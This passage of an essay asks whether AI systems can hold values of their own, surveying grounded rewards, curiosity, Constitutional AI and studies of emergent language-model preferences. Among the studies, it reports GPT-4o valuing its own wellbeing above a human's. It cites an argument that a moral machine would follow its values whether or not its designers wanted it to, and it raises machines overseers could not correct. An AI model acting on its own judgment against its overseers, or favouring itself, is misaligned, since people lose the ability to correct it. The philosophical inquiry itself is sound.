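Silver and Sutton want to go well beyond games and benchmarks. They object to what they call human prejudgment, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover strategies its raters don't appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a program meant to limit global warming. A person can also be part of the environment. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges only the recipe gives a prejudgment.

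The magazine's publisher could reward the program according to how many copies each issue sells. Suppose the editor thinks that fog is dull and that nobody will buy an issue with fog on the cover. If foggy covers sell well, the program can learn that she was wrong about the readers, which it couldn't have learned from her scores. This is a gain over both methods. But the readers' purchases are human choices too, and the publisher chose to count sales instead of complaints or prizes. If the editor still thinks fog is dull, the sales figures can't prove her wrong.

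Silver and Sutton accept that people should choose the goal. In their proposal, a user might ask a system to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combined the signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimization, with the user's feedback on top and the measured signals underneath. With a small amount of human data, the system could then learn a great deal on its own, but the human data would still set the direction of that learning.

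Even that may be hard to achieve. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the paper, strongly disputes that it is straightforward to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare.

Silver and Sutton also argue from the history of science. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. Experience would correct only some inherited values in the same way. A system trained on the writings of ancient slave owners might have learned that slaves were content, and observation could refute that. But if it had also learned that their suffering didn't matter, even precise measurements of the suffering wouldn't show that this was wrong.

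### Curiosity and compression

Engineers can also give a program a drive of its own. In the simplest version of artificial curiosity, the program gets a reward whenever something surprises it. Unfortunately, random static on a television is always surprising, so a program like this may never stop watching it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, suggested rewarding progress instead. If $C$ is the number of bits the program needs to store everything it has seen, the reward for learning from a new picture is

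$$C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}$$

where both numbers cover the same pictures. The first few herons teach the program what feathers look like, so it can store all its herons more compactly and gets a large reward. The five-hundredth heron teaches it almost nothing. Static teaches it nothing at all, because random dots have no pattern to find.

If the publisher ran this program on the archive, it would develop preferences that nobody had taught it. It would favor pictures of fog until it understood fog, then move on to something else. The programmer chose the drive, but he couldn't have predicted which pictures the program would favor. Nobody labelled anything, and no person's judgment defines the right answer. This may be the clearest case among the candidates of a standard that contains no human evaluations.

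The publisher also has little reason to adopt this standard. The program may learn a lot about feathers from a poor photograph of a heron, and it might learn even more from a photograph of a cruelly made trap. Schmidhuber has argued that progress of this kind is what people find interesting too. That would be a reason to pay attention to the program's choices, but only because they resemble ours. Silver and Sutton mention curiosity mainly as a way to help agents discover new behaviour and break out of repetitive patterns, which makes it a means to some other goal.

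### Written principles and AI judges

In another approach, people write principles and a language model judges answers by them. Anthropic published the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answers a question, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. In the original experiments, AI judgments replaced human labels for harmfulness, but people still labelled helpfulness.

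The editor could write "be fair to the people in the picture" and have a language model apply the rule to a million photographs. Hardly any of the labels would come from her, but she would have written the rule, and the model would have learned what "fair" means from human writing. Its labels could still differ from the ones she would give. If it labelled every unflattering picture unfair, it would reject thousands of good portraits, and she would have to notice this and rewrite the rule.

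*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It warns that as AI judges and synthetic data replace human annotators, people may lose ways to dispute the values in a model. This is a reason to worry about AI feedback even though its principles come from people. An annotator who thinks a rule is wrong can complain, and disagreement among annotators can show that the rule is unclear, but a model that applies the rule consistently may hide both problems.

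A developer could let the model write the principles as well. No person would then have chosen them, and we would need to ask what values the model already had.

### Preferences that appear in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which state in each pair they would prefer. Larger models gave more consistent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circular preference, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

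Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have asked for. The researchers estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

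If these are values, nobody chose them, but they could still have come from people. As models grew, their preferences became more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers train them on much of the same text, most of which people wrote. Presumably few of those writers would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person, but combining many people's judgments can produce a ranking that none of them holds, as the five editors' votes did. The researchers didn't test their explanation by training a model on different writing.

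Later experiments cast doubt on how meaningful these preferences are. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes they tested stayed in broadly the same order, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. The formula helps to explain this, because a modest change in the utilities makes a large difference to the number of lives. If $a$ is 1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that their $b$ values differ by $\ln 10$, or 2.3. Raising the difference to 3.2 changes the rate to about 25 to one.

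Other kinds of wording can matter even more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models rarely prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but it distinguishes this from ignoring features that shouldn't matter. A model that avoids such cycles can still be swayed by irrelevant features.

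In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model that likes something will like more of it at least as much. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these tests with reasoning turned off and 58.6% with it turned on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3% respectively, so consistency didn't simply increase with size. The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Another language model, GPT-5.5, helped decide which sets of versions were in a sensible order.

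A model's preferences might also be consistent but have no effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model won. Other language models judged the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

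| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its text won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | An outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | No promised outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to try harder, but not when the promised outcome matched their stated preferences. Harmful outcomes made their work worse, so the promised consequences did have some effect. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. If the models had other preferences, the effect on their work was too small to detect.

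None of this shows that a machine couldn't have values of its own. People's choices also depend on wording, as the bets and the keyboard prices showed, and few of us conclude that people have no values. But the experiments do show that consistent answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of values, especially values that are supposed to guide action.

### Children, evolution and stakes

So far, the candidates that would be most useful to the publisher all depend on people for a goal, a principle or a body of writing. But the editor also learned her taste from an older editor, who had learned it from somebody else. Children get their manners and much of their morality from parents, teachers and friends, and the hunger, fear and affection they start with came from evolution. If a machine's values aren't its own because they came from earlier judgments, the editor's values don't seem to be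 her own either.

This objection seriously weakens the stronger conclusion. If we trace the editor's values back far enough, we reach animals that nobody taught and natural selection, which makes no judgments. Values must therefore have arisen at least once without earlier judgments. The sceptic's four premises give no reason why this couldn't happen again in a machine.

Kim and colleagues consider the suggestion that machines could learn ethics through simulated evolution, and object that a norm isn't valid just because it evolved. They are right, but the same is true of norms that evolved in people, so human values need justification too.

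One reply to the objection is that people can revise what they inherit, because they have experiences and stakes of their own. A child may learn from her parents that teasing is harmless, then change her mind when other children tease her. The editor may print a picture of a grieving family, meet the father, and never print one like it again. A program that has read every description of humiliation still has nothing to lose by being humiliated, so it can't check what it was taught in the same way.

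This is a real difference between the editor and the program that predicts her scores, but it is less clear that every machine must lack stakes. Physics World reports that Silver wants AI to learn like a baby exploring its world, and the agents that he and Sutton describe would have long histories in which things went well or badly by some measure. Engineers would have chosen the measure, but evolution made burns hurt, and burns still matter to us. We don't know whether anything could matter to such an agent the way a burn matters to a child. A falling reward signal wouldn't be enough to tell us, because a thermostat also keeps a number near a target.

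Another reply is that a person who learns a first standard from a teacher is free to develop a different one, while a program trained on the teacher's judgments is not. Suppose the editor trains an apprentice. He copies her for a few years, then starts choosing foggy pictures. She objects, they argue, and she may eventually come to see what he likes about them. If a program trained on her old scores started to choose foggy pictures, the training would count each choice as an error and push the program back toward her scores.

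Parents do correct their children, and a developer could let a program depart from its labels. The second reply therefore supports only the sceptic's original argument about two particular methods, not the claim about all machines. It also suggests why developers may not want a machine to have values of its own. The publisher can argue with an apprentice or fire him, but people might not be able to do either with a very capable machine that came to value something they didn't.

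### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, human judgments may be evidence about morality, as the editor's scores were evidence about sharpness. A program could learn from the scores at first and later find that some of them were wrong.

*Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral reasoning to a proof. If values are objective, a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who reason correctly would all reach the same result. Agreement between people and machines would depend only on both being rational agents who can track moral reality, not on any peculiarity of human nature. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

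The sceptic dismisses this possibility too quickly. Learning from people first would not rule it out. Children learn arithmetic from their teachers, but 7 + 5 would be 12 even if the teachers had said 13, and a bright child could discover the mistake. Nor does Hume's gap rule out moral facts. Hume argued that no "ought" follows from premises without one, but a realist thinks that some premises about what we ought to do are true. With their test for the watch thief, Kim and colleagues try to reach such a premise by reasoning about action, without consulting anyone's preferences.

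In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether AlphaProof is right, but nobody has built one for ethics, and philosophers don't agree on the axioms it would use. Suppose a machine produced an argument for a previously unknown duty never to photograph strangers. We would use moral judgments we already had to decide whether to accept its reasons. A realist can say that this is only how we find out about the duty, which would exist whether or not we found it. But the publisher has to decide now whether to follow the machine, and she can rely only on her own judgment and other people's.

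Knowing a moral fact may also be different from caring about it. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without some motive to avoid it. Others point to people who know they are doing wrong and don't mind. If the second view is right, a machine could discover every moral truth and have no motive to act on any of them. *Against Coercion* avoids the problem by assuming that the machine is a genuine moral agent, so someone would still have to work out how to build one.

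The realist's case would be stronger if machines with very different origins reasoned their way to the same moral views. The best explanation might then be that they had discovered the same moral facts, just as astronomers in different countries report the same comet because they have all seen it. The growing agreement among language models isn't evidence of this sort, because they learned from much of the same human writing. A better test would use machines that had never read any of that writing, though they would need some other way to learn what suffering or a promise is.
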